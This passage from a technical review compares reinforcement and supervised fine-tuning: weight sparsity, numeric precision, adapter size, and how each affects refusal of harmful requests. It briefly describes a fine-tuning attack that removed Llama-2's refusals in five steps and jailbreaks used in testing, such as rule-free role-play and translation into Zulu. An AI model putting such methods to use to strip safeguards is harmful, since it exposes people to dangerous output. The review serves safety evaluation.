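The researchers counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance strongly affects some of their results. The next table compares it with a tolerance a thousand times stricter.

| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
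| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

A fixed tolerance is a poor choice because weights differ so much in size. Zhu and colleagues point out that it would count a weight as unchanged even if it doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002. They instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By this test, sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, was 36 to 92 percent after RFT and 0.6 to 19 percent after SFT. RFT still left more weights unchanged, but several RFT models were less sparse than the 2025 headline figure of 5 to 30 percent of weights changed suggests. The least sparse were versions of a 1.5B model trained for especially long on a mixture of tasks.

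### Sparse updates that are not low-rank

A sparse update changes few of the numbers in a weight matrix. A low-rank update may change all of them, but every row of the update is a linear combination of the same few rows. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows that can be combined in this way to produce all of its rows.

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
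$$

The matrix on the left has only three nonzero entries but a rank of 3, the highest possible. The one on the right has no zeros and a rank of 1, because every row is the same. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix like the one on the left would change 0.02 percent of the weights and still have full rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RFT updates resemble the left-hand matrix. In four models, the average rank of the updates was between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. The changes were also spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices, so freezing most of the layers would not reproduce what RFT does. The exception was the layer normalization weights, which rescale the signal between steps and hardly changed.

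But a full-rank update is weak evidence that learning the task required many independent changes. Rank counts a very small component the same as a large one, and rounding the entries of a low-rank update one by one will usually raise its rank. Full rank also doesn't distinguish the two methods, because Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tested, including supervised fine-tuning.

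### Overlap between runs

In two comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues, separate RFT runs changed more of the same weights than expected by chance. The first comparison used an 8B model trained twice with DPO, with different random seeds. About 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. The second compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that also used different data and a different seed. The PRIME run changed 59 percent of the weights that DPO had changed (23 percent by chance), and the DPO run changed 33 percent of those that PRIME had changed (13 percent by chance).

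They also tested whether it was enough to train only the weights that change. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, and then trained again from the same starting point with all other weights frozen. The partly frozen model did slightly better than the fully trained one, averaging 41.9 instead of 40.3 with DPO and 72.2 instead of 69.8 with PRIME. Evidently the other weights did not need to change. The method doesn't save any training by itself, because it takes a full run to find out which weights to train.

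The researchers make the stronger claim that the second run produces almost the same model as the first. They report that 94.0 percent of the weights matched with DPO and 90.5 percent with PRIME. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights cannot differ. If about 80 percent were frozen, as the sparsity of the published models suggests, then only about 70 percent of the trained weights matched with DPO and about half with PRIME. All the weights matched within 0.0001, but that tolerance is so loose that many weights changed by training might also match their original values.

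### The precision objection

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. It can represent very large and very small numbers, but only 128 different values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart:

$$\frac{1/32-1/64}{128}=\frac{1}{8192}\approx 0.00012$$

Suppose a training step would raise a weight of about 0.02 by 0.000001. The new value is much closer to the old stored number than to the next one bfloat16 can represent, so the computer rounds it back and the weight doesn't change. If the weights are stored only in bfloat16, the same thing happens at every later step. Ten thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged, although together they should have raised it by 0.01.

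Float32, a 32-bit format, has about 65,000 times as many values in the same range, so it can record the step. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. They give no figures for this test, but it is a serious objection. RFT's updates would have changed nearly all the weights, but most of the changes were too small to record in bfloat16.

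The share of weights that an update changes can depend on the number format in which they are stored. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared float32 and bfloat16 copies of a 30B model's weights during GRPO training. After an update, 99.46 percent of the float32 weights had changed, but less than 1 percent of the bfloat16 weights had.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why this happens in RFT in particular. The usual optimizer, Adam, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step will usually change a weight stored in bfloat16 only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. In the five models they examined, about 95 to 98 percent of the weights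 were larger than that.

They found that about 99 percent of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99 percent had nonzero gradients. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' account of their PRIME run, which assumed that unchanged weights had received no gradient. The share of unchanged weights is higher here than in the published models because it covers one step instead of a whole run.

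The learning rate could also explain much of the difference between RFT and SFT. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, RFT typically uses lower rates because large updates make it unstable, and their GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RFT, most of the sparsity disappeared. SFT might therefore look sparse too at a low enough rate. Similarly, gentler settings removed much of the forgetting in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues.

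The source of the training answers may matter less than it first seemed. Miahi and Belilovsky generated new answers only every 32 steps, so most of the training data came from an outdated model, yet each step left more than 98.5 percent of the weights unchanged. But an outdated copy of the same model still writes very similar answers, so this is a much milder test than training on another model's answers.

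### Keeping a float32 master copy

Trainers commonly keep a master copy of the weights in float32 to avoid losing small updates. The optimizer changes the master copy, and the computer makes a rounded bfloat16 copy of it each time the model runs. Small steps can then add up until the rounded value changes. The next table shows how many steps of 0.000001 in the same direction this takes for weights of different sizes.

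| Weight | Gap between neighboring bfloat16 values | Steps until the rounded value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000008 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 62 |
| just above 1 | 0.0078 | about 3,900 |

Without a master copy, only the first of these weights would ever change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. The last row may also explain why the layer normalization weights hardly changed, since they usually start at 1.

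The best reply to the precision objection relies on the master copy. Zhu and colleagues point out that their training software keeps the optimizer's records and the gradient sums in float32, so rounding alone can't explain why so many weights were still the same after hundreds of steps. They argue that RFT consistently makes only small changes in certain parts of the model, and that bfloat16 hides those changes.

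This reply is only partly convincing. Precise gradients and optimizer records don't help if the weights are stored only in bfloat16. Even with a higher-precision master copy, small steps add up only if they mostly go in the same direction. One of Zhu and colleagues' setups used 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. By a rough calculation, a weight near 0.02 would move by 0.0013, or about ten bfloat16 values, if every step went the same way. If the direction of each step were random, the weight would typically move by only 0.000036, which is less than the 0.00006 needed to change its rounded value. Rounding and ordinary noise could therefore leave many weights unchanged even if training didn't favor certain parts of the model.

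### Where the changes fall

To see which weights RFT changes, Zhu and colleagues also compared five versions of a 1.5B model, each trained by a different developer with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two versions changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns, and the stripes appeared early in training and became denser.

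The researchers described these locations using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into patterns ranked by strength. They called a weight "principal" if it was among the largest in a matrix rebuilt from only the strongest patterns. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damages reasoning. RFT changed fewer principal weights, and more near-zero weights, than chance would predict. It also left the strongest patterns nearly intact, while SFT rotated them and changed their strengths considerably more. Models trained with RFT to use tools and carry out long tasks showed the same signs.

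The researchers' explanation has three parts. Each step of RFT changes the model's answers only slightly, which limits how much the weights can change. The structure of the trained model then directs the changes away from the principal weights, where small changes have large effects. Finally, rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes.

This could help explain why RFT preserves prior abilities, but rounding would also produce several of the same observations. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights must move further before their stored values change. The same small weights are the easiest to change in every run, so the weights changed in different runs should overlap more than they would by chance.

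One experiment was meant to show that the model's structure determines which weights change. The researchers rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4B model without changing its answers, then compared the weights that training changed with those changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. The locations of the changes therefore depend on how the weights are arranged. But rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small, so rounding could also have produced this result.

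A more informative test trained only some of the weights and froze the rest. These are the average scores of the 1.5B model on four math tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Smallest and all non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
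| Random choice | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as the researchers expected, but the score was only about 1.5 points lower than when training the other half. Even training a random choice of weights came within about two points of full training, which suggests that many different sets of weights can support the same improvement. The principal weights are large, so they would also have been slower to change in bfloat16. Repeating the test in float32 would help separate this effect from the researchers' explanation. The tests measured only math, so they don't show whether avoiding the principal weights protects anything else.

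### How small an adapter suffices

Developers often train a small adapter instead of the full model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter has one column in *B* and one row in *A*, or 8,192 numbers, which is about 0.05 percent of the number in *W*. A rank-32 adapter has about 262,000.

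*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, found that even a rank-1 adapter can match full training in reinforcement learning, as Zhu and colleagues report. Ordinary RFT makes sparse, full-rank updates, but a rank-1 adapter's update is usually dense, changing nearly every entry of the weight matrix at least slightly. If both kinds of update reach the same performance, RFT needs neither sparsity nor high rank to learn the task.

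Zhu and colleagues think that small adapters work because RFT needs only modest changes outside the strongest patterns in the weights. They tested this by comparing LoRA with PiSSA, a variant whose adapter starts from those patterns. On the 1.5B model, with ranks from 8 to 64 and three learning rates, PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA, and at higher rates its training often collapsed early. Results were similar on a 3B Llama model. The runs lasted only 200 steps, but they suggest that an adapter designed for SFT may not suit RFT.

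These experiments measured how well the adapters learned the target task, not how much the model forgot. A small adapter limits how many values training can adjust, but not how large those values become or how strongly they affect other tasks.

### Small weight changes and large changes in behavior

In the image classifier described earlier, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, and much less well than KL divergence did. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones. They couldn't test sparsity and rank as predictors because, without rounding, every update was dense and had full rank.

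The mathematics of small updates shows why size alone is not enough. If Δ is the change in the weights, the resulting KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, the measure of sensitivity that Lai and colleagues used. Suppose the sensitivity is 10,000 for one weight and 1 for another. Changing the first weight by 0.01 produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, while changing the second by the same amount produces 0.00005 nats. *F* also depends on the prompts, so a weight change that hardly affects math answers could strongly affect answers to harmful requests.

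Internal representations may be more informative than counts of changed weights. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. Their measure equals 1 when the relations between paragraphs are the same as in the original model. RFT models scored 0.94, while SFT models with similar scores on the target task scored only 0.56. This supports the view that RFT disturbs the model less, and the measure doesn't depend on counting rounded weights. However, in the image classifier, changes in internal activations predicted forgetting no better than the best measures of weight change.

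Small weight changes can weaken a model's refusals. In the attack by Qi and colleagues, five update steps were enough to make Llama-2 answer many harmful requests, and at ordinary learning rates five steps leave every weight close to its original value. A provider that found only tiny changes in a customer's tuned model would still have to test whether it refuses harmful requests.

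## Refusal after tuning on harmless tasks

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested how models tuned on math and code respond to harmful requests. They concluded that RFT leaves safety essentially unchanged while SFT damages it. Their results favor RFT, but less strongly than this conclusion suggests.

The researchers work at Duke University and at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, where the first author was an intern. AWS sells model customization, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

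### Eight tuned models and 1,418 harmful prompts

Cho and colleagues compared eight tuned models with their starting models, all in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Six had undergone RFT with a verifiable reward, five on math and one on writing code. The researchers trained three of these and took the other three from public projects. The remaining two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, are public reasoning models that other groups built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using SFT.

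The harmful prompts came from five existing sets. The largest was a sample of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests. The others were 178 requests for hate speech, 100 prompts that raise physical safety concerns, 100 harmful questions from an older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40 prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration.

Two automatic judges rated the answers. One scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4. The other, a classifier from the HarmBench project, labeled each answer as harmful or not, and the harmfulness rate is the share labeled harmful.

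The researchers then calculated paired differences. If the original model answers a prompt harmlessly and the tuned model answers it harmfully, the difference in the harmfulness rate for that prompt is +1. If both behave alike, it is 0. Since both models face the same prompts, a few especially provocative ones can't distort the comparison. These are the average differences, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

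| Method | Change in score (0 to 4) | Change in harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −0.032 (−0.041 to −0.023) |
| SFT | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +0.248 (0.227 to 0.267) |

On average, then, RFT lowered the harmfulness rate by 3 percentage points and SFT raised it by 25.

### The eight models separately

The paper also gives each model's rate on each set of prompts. Weighting these rates by the number of prompts in each set reproduces both averages and gives an overall rate for each model.

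| Starting model | Tuning | Rate before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RFT on math | 26.0% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RFT on math, GRPO | 59.8% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RFT on math, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RFT on code | 14.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RFT on math | 14.5% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RFT on math | 9.8% | +4.0 |
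| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | +34.3 |

The average fall in the rate of harmful answers after RFT comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is a base model, not a finished assistant, and it answered 60 percent of the prompts harmfully before any tuning, so there was little refusal to preserve. In the other four RFT runs, the rate rose. Customers normally tune a finished assistant, and in the three runs that started from one, the rate rose by an average of 2.3 points.

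The largest fall in harmfulness rate, 20.4 points, is also the least certain. One table in the paper lists the starting model for this run as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and another lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the second were right, RFT would have raised the harmfulness rate by 25 points, as much as SFT did on average. The first is probably right, because the tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) is 66.2 percent, close to the Math model's 65.6 and far from the Instruct model's 91.4. In that case, tuning hardly improved the model on GSM8K, and its score on harder problems fell by 6 points. Under the HarmBench classifier's rules, vague or very short answers don't count as harmful, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from poor answers.

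The 32B model allows the closest comparison of the two methods, because all three tuned versions started from the same assistant. RFT raised its rate by 4 points, and the two SFT recipes raised it by 15 and 34. Most of the prompts came from BeaverTails, which also accounted for nearly all of the increase after RFT. The rate there rose from 9.9 percent to 15.7 percent after RFT, and to 27.5 and 50.3 percent after the two SFT recipes. By a rough calculation, the 5.8-point rise after RFT is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but RFT still did much less damage here than SFT.

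### A high p-value

Cho and colleagues support the claim that RFT maintains safety partly with high p-values, 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate. These come from a one-sided test for an increase in harmfulness, with no change as the default assumption. The high p-values mean that the data contain no evidence of an increase on average, but they don't show that harmfulness stayed the same. A very small study would also often produce high p-values.

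The confidence intervals are more informative, and they rule out any sizable increase in the average for these six models on prompts like these. But they only account for chance in the prompts and answers, not for differences between models, and a customer wants to know about a model outside these six. If the six changes in the table are treated as a sample of possible RFT runs, the 95 percent interval for the average change is −13 to +7 points. That calculation is crude because the six runs share starting models and methods, but it shows that six runs can establish little about RFT in general.

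### Two public models as the SFT side

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the SFT and RFT models differ in more than the training method. The makers of OpenThinker and s1.1 chose their own data and settings, and Cho and colleagues did not train any model with SFT on the problems they used for RFT. (They identify those problems as GSM8K in the main text but as MATH in the appendix.) The comparison therefore does not show whether SFT on the same problems would have raised the harmfulness rate by 2 points or by 25.

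The two SFT models' rates ended 19 points apart, while OpenThinker's was only 11 points above the RFT model's. Differences in data and settings between the two SFT models evidently mattered at least as much here as the choice between OpenThinker's recipe and RFT.

The SFT models also learned far more. On AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, the original 32B model solved 13.3 percent of the problems. RFT raised this to 16.7 percent, which is one more problem out of 30, while the SFT models OpenThinker and s1.1 reached 60.0 and 53.3 percent. As with forgetting, a method that changes a model very little will usually preserve more of it. These results don't show how many refusals an RFT model would keep if it had improved by 40 points.

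The test format may also have affected the results. After each harmful request, the researchers began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." They used no system prompt and none of the usual chat markers. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) cites an argument that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. If so, a test that supplies those tokens removes part of the protection a deployed assistant would have. The RFT models that Cho and colleagues trained had also been trained with this exact opening, while the two public SFT models had not. This could have helped or hurt the RFT models. The 32B RFT model's harmfulness scores changed when the researchers dropped the opening.

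### The bound on safety drift

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for RFT to preserve safety. They describe a model's answer to a prompt as a choice among a finite set of "paths", roughly ways of approaching the answer. A path *r* has a probability *g*(*r*) of earning the reward and a probability *s*(*r*) of being safe. If *p*₀(*r*) is how often the original model takes a path and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result of RFT is

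$$p^{*}(r)=\frac{p_0(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where the average E is over the original model's paths. This is the reweighting from the section on theory, applied to paths. The change in the safety rate follows directly:

$$\text{change in safety}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if rewarded paths tend to be safer than the rest and negative if they tend to be less safe. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and RFT leaves safety unchanged. The researchers assume the two are independent when the verifiable reward is well designed.

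Suppose the original model has four equally likely paths for some prompt, two correct and two wrong, and one path in each pair is safe. RFT removes the wrong paths, and half of the remaining answers are safe, as before. If instead both correct paths are unsafe and both wrong ones are safe, the same training lowers the safety rate from 50 percent to zero. It is plausible that correctness and safety are independent for arithmetic, where a correct answer is no more dangerous than a wrong one. Independence is less plausible for a task in chemistry or computer security, where detailed and accurate answers may be both better rewarded and more dangerous.

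For cases where independence fails, the paper gives a worst-case bound:

$$|\text{change in safety}|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(p^{*}\,\|\,p_0)},\qquad \chi^2(p^{*}\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_r\frac{p^{*}(r)^2}{p_0(r)}-1$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures how far the new distribution lies from the old one. The bound depends on β, and the researchers trained with very small values, 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. With β = 0.001, a correct path has a weight of *e*¹⁰⁰⁰ and a wrong one has a weight of 1, so the ideal RFT model would almost never take a wrong path.

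If the original model was right half the time, every correct path becomes twice as likely and every wrong one disappears. The divergence is then 0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 0² − 1, which equals 1, and its square root is also 1. The bound therefore allows the safety rate to change by 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. A more careful derivation would lower the bound to 50 points, but no further, because the safety rate in the second example above falls by exactly that much.

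A much heavier penalty, β = 5, lowers the bound to 10 points, but the success rate then rises only from 50 to 55 percent. In this example the bound is twice the improvement on the task at any penalty, so it can rule out a large change in safety only when the model has barely improved.

The bigger problem is that the theory treats each prompt separately. Harmful requests are not among the training prompts, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them. On this theory, neither RFT on arithmetic nor SFT on harmless data could affect a model's answers about explosives, but SFT on harmless data does weaken refusals. The theory, like the two-curve model described earlier, leaves out the weights that all prompts share, so it can't explain why RFT would be safer than SFT.

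### Two safety tests inside an average

*Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the prior tasks in its matched runs because fine-tuning often erodes safety. In those runs, GRPO lost almost nothing on average, while SFT lost up to 38.5 points.

Chen and colleagues report only the average over five prior tasks, two of which test safety and three of which test abilities such as math and exam knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B tuned on MMLU with GRPO, that average rose by 0.2 points. Safety may not have changed, but the average would also have risen by 0.2 if each safety test had fallen by 7 points and each of the other three had risen by 5. Losses that large seem unlikely across all the models and tasks, because the average changed little under GRPO nearly every time, and gains on the other tests would have had to cancel the losses by coincidence in each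 case.

The SFT averages are even harder to interpret, because a 38.5-point loss could be mostly lost refusals or mostly lost math. Joshi and colleagues eliminated that loss with gentler SFT settings. If lost refusals were part of it, the gentler settings probably protected refusals too, but only separate scores could confirm this.

### Six objectives on fixed data

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, task and training settings the same and varied the objective, the quantity that training minimizes. This avoids most of the confounding in the comparison by Cho and colleagues. But all six objectives train on fixed answers, so none is on-policy. The study is therefore about alternatives to plain SFT rather than RFT.

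Besides SFT, the researchers tested DPO and ORPO, which both learn from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO uses only the comparison, while ORPO adds it to the ordinary SFT loss. Conditional fine-tuning puts a "safe" or "unsafe" label before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will associate the bad behavior with the instruction and not show it otherwise. The sixth method is SFT with a KL penalty.

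The study tuned small adapters for five models on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of text. The tasks were school math, engineering questions, legal reasoning and computer security. To test safety, it disguised harmful requests with five common jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character without rules or translating the request into Zulu. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that produced a harmful answer.

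Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective has little effect on safety in short runs but a large effect in longer ones. With more training, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the increase. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 800,000 tokens of math, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7 percent and an accuracy of 60.0 percent, compared with 9.3 percent and 73.5 percent for inoculation prompting.

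Their own averages don't fit this conclusion well. The next table shows attack success rates against the same Llama model, averaged over all five attacks and all lengths of training, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | School math | Engineering | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
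| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

On school math, SFT had the second-lowest rate and the KL penalty the highest. On the other three tasks, all six methods were within about 1.5 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error. Averaging over short runs could hide differences that appear only in long ones, and the graph that shows those differences most clearly covers only one jailbreak. Still, a method that consistently limits vulnerability seems unlikely to have the highest average.

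The printed formula for the KL penalty subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward the model for moving away from the original. This is probably a misprint, but if the code also subtracted it, that could help explain the result.

A simpler possible explanation for ORPO's low rate on math is that it included some safety training that SFT lacked. For both DPO and ORPO, the researchers put unsafe answers among the ones the model should avoid. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO did no better than SFT. The study gives little reason to expect that adding a KL penalty to SFT would protect refusals as RFT seems to.

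### SFT on ordinary tasks

We don't know how much a matched SFT run would have harmed the models in the study by Cho and colleagues, but newer work gives some idea. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tuned four assistants on tasks with checkable answers. They used only SFT, with small adapters, and tried four adapter settings for five epochs each.

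Unlike most studies of safety after fine-tuning, this one chose among the runs as a customer would, by taking the version with the best accuracy on the target task. The researchers then gave it 1,840 harmful prompts from several collections. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. These are the harmfulness rates before tuning and after SFT on each of four datasets:

| Model | Before | School math | Science reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
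|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On school math, SFT raised the rate by 1.8 points for the 8B Llama model and 0.2 for the 8B Qwen model. Both changes are about as small as those Cho and colleagues found after RFT on assistants. This suggests that the 25-point rise has more to do with OpenThinker and s1.1 than with SFT on math in general. It doesn't show that SFT and RFT are equally safe, because the models, prompts and judges differ.

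Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs of training and then fell, for reasons the researchers don't know. Qi and colleagues tested their models after one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, so they may have measured harmfulness near its peak.

Large drops in refusal after tuning on harmless data also appear in other recent work. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests to between 62 and 67 percent, and fine-tuning it on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, reduced the rate to between 60.5 and 65.5 percent. The harm from SFT on harmless data therefore ranges from almost none to substantial, so a single pair of SFT models is a poor baseline for judging RFT.

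A customer who controls the weights can also repair some of the damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the adapter after training so that it interferes less with the difference between the assistant and its base model. On school math, SafeLoRA lowered the 8B Llama model's harmfulness from 6.9 to 3.2 percent and its accuracy by less than one point. On science reasoning, however, it raised the same model's harmfulness from 3.6 to 6.7 percent and lowered its accuracy by four points. SafeLoRA needs the weights of both the assistant and its base model, so a customer of a closed service can't apply it.

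### How judges go wrong

The very high rates of unsafe answers after tuning on ARC, 48.7 and 35.8 percent, mostly reflect classification errors, not a loss of safety. ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and the tuned models lost the ability to answer open questions. When asked how to do something harmful, they often replied with just a letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although they contained no harmful information.

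The HarmBench classifier that Cho and colleagues used would probably make the opposite mistake, because its instructions exclude very short answers from counting as harmful. It would rate a model that answers every request with one letter as perfectly safe. The same damage could therefore make SFT look dangerous or harmless, depending on the judge. The problem is most serious when the two methods change the style of answers by different amounts, as they typically do.

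Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their harmfulness. They measure coherence with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the target task, so that a model tuned on multiple-choice questions gets harmful multiple-choice questions. Such requests would be closer to how people might misuse the model.

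Judges can disagree about coherent answers too. The researchers compared Llama Guard with a second classifier that checks only whether the model complied with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with general information and a warning. For the smallest model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. In Cho and colleagues' results, the model tuned on code had a slightly higher harmfulness rate than the original model, but its average harmfulness score was 0.2 points lower.

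The choice of test prompts can even determine whether tuning appears to make a model safer or more harmful. After tuning on school math, the 8B Llama model was much less harmful than the original on prompts from SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) notes that searching for typical refusal phrases undercounts refusals in tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. For example, a search for "I'm sorry" would miss a blunt one-sentence refusal. Because SFT changes a model's wording more than RFT does, such a search would tend to exaggerate the damage from SFT.

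### Needless refusals

Cho and colleagues used only prompts meant to be unsafe, so their study can't detect needless refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues likewise tested refusal only with disguised harmful requests.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* has a better design for this purpose, although it covers only SFT. It tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 math problems and measured refusals on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. If refusals fall only on the harmful prompts, the model has become less safe, but if they fall on both sets, part of the change may be welcome. Each version of the training method used the same five random samples of problems, so differences between versions don't come from the choice of problems. Running the same test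 on GRPO and SFT models with equal gains in math would answer the question Cho and colleagues raised.

### On-policy training and refusals

If on-policy data is what protects a model's other abilities, it might protect refusals for the same reason. The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which training a model to refuse weakens its reasoning. They trained models on their own answers, using a frozen copy of the model with extra safety instructions as the teacher.

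With the same data, on-policy training gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed answers. The advantage was largest for small models, at 8.9 points for one with 1.5 billion weights and 5.5 points for one with 0.6 billion. On-policy training mostly changed the early tokens that determine whether an answer complies. These results are good evidence that on-policy training can change refusals without much damage to reasoning, but not that on-policy training on math leaves refusals unchanged.

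How a model originally learned to refuse may matter as much as how a customer tunes it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), models learned safe behavior from a teacher before ordinary fine-tuning on school math. Attacks succeeded more often after the math tuning, but the increase was smaller for models that had learned from the teacher on-policy. Models that had learned from the teacher's own answers sometimes lost more safety than models with standard safety training. Customers of a closed model can't influence its original safety training and usually have no information about it.

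Training a model on its own answers can also weaken its safety, even when the material is harmless. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* found that this can happen gradually over repeated rounds of self-distillation. RFT adds a grader, but a grader that checks only math cannot correct a gradual loss of refusals.

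## Cases in which reinforcement fine-tuning weakened refusal or changed behavior broadly

Cho and colleagues found no loss of safety on average in RFT runs where the reward was unrelated to harmful requests. Other studies have found much larger changes after RFT, mostly when the reward favored something that conflicted with the behavior being tested. Few of these studies also trained a matched SFT model, so most show that RFT can do damage but not that SFT would have done less.

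### Unanswerable questions

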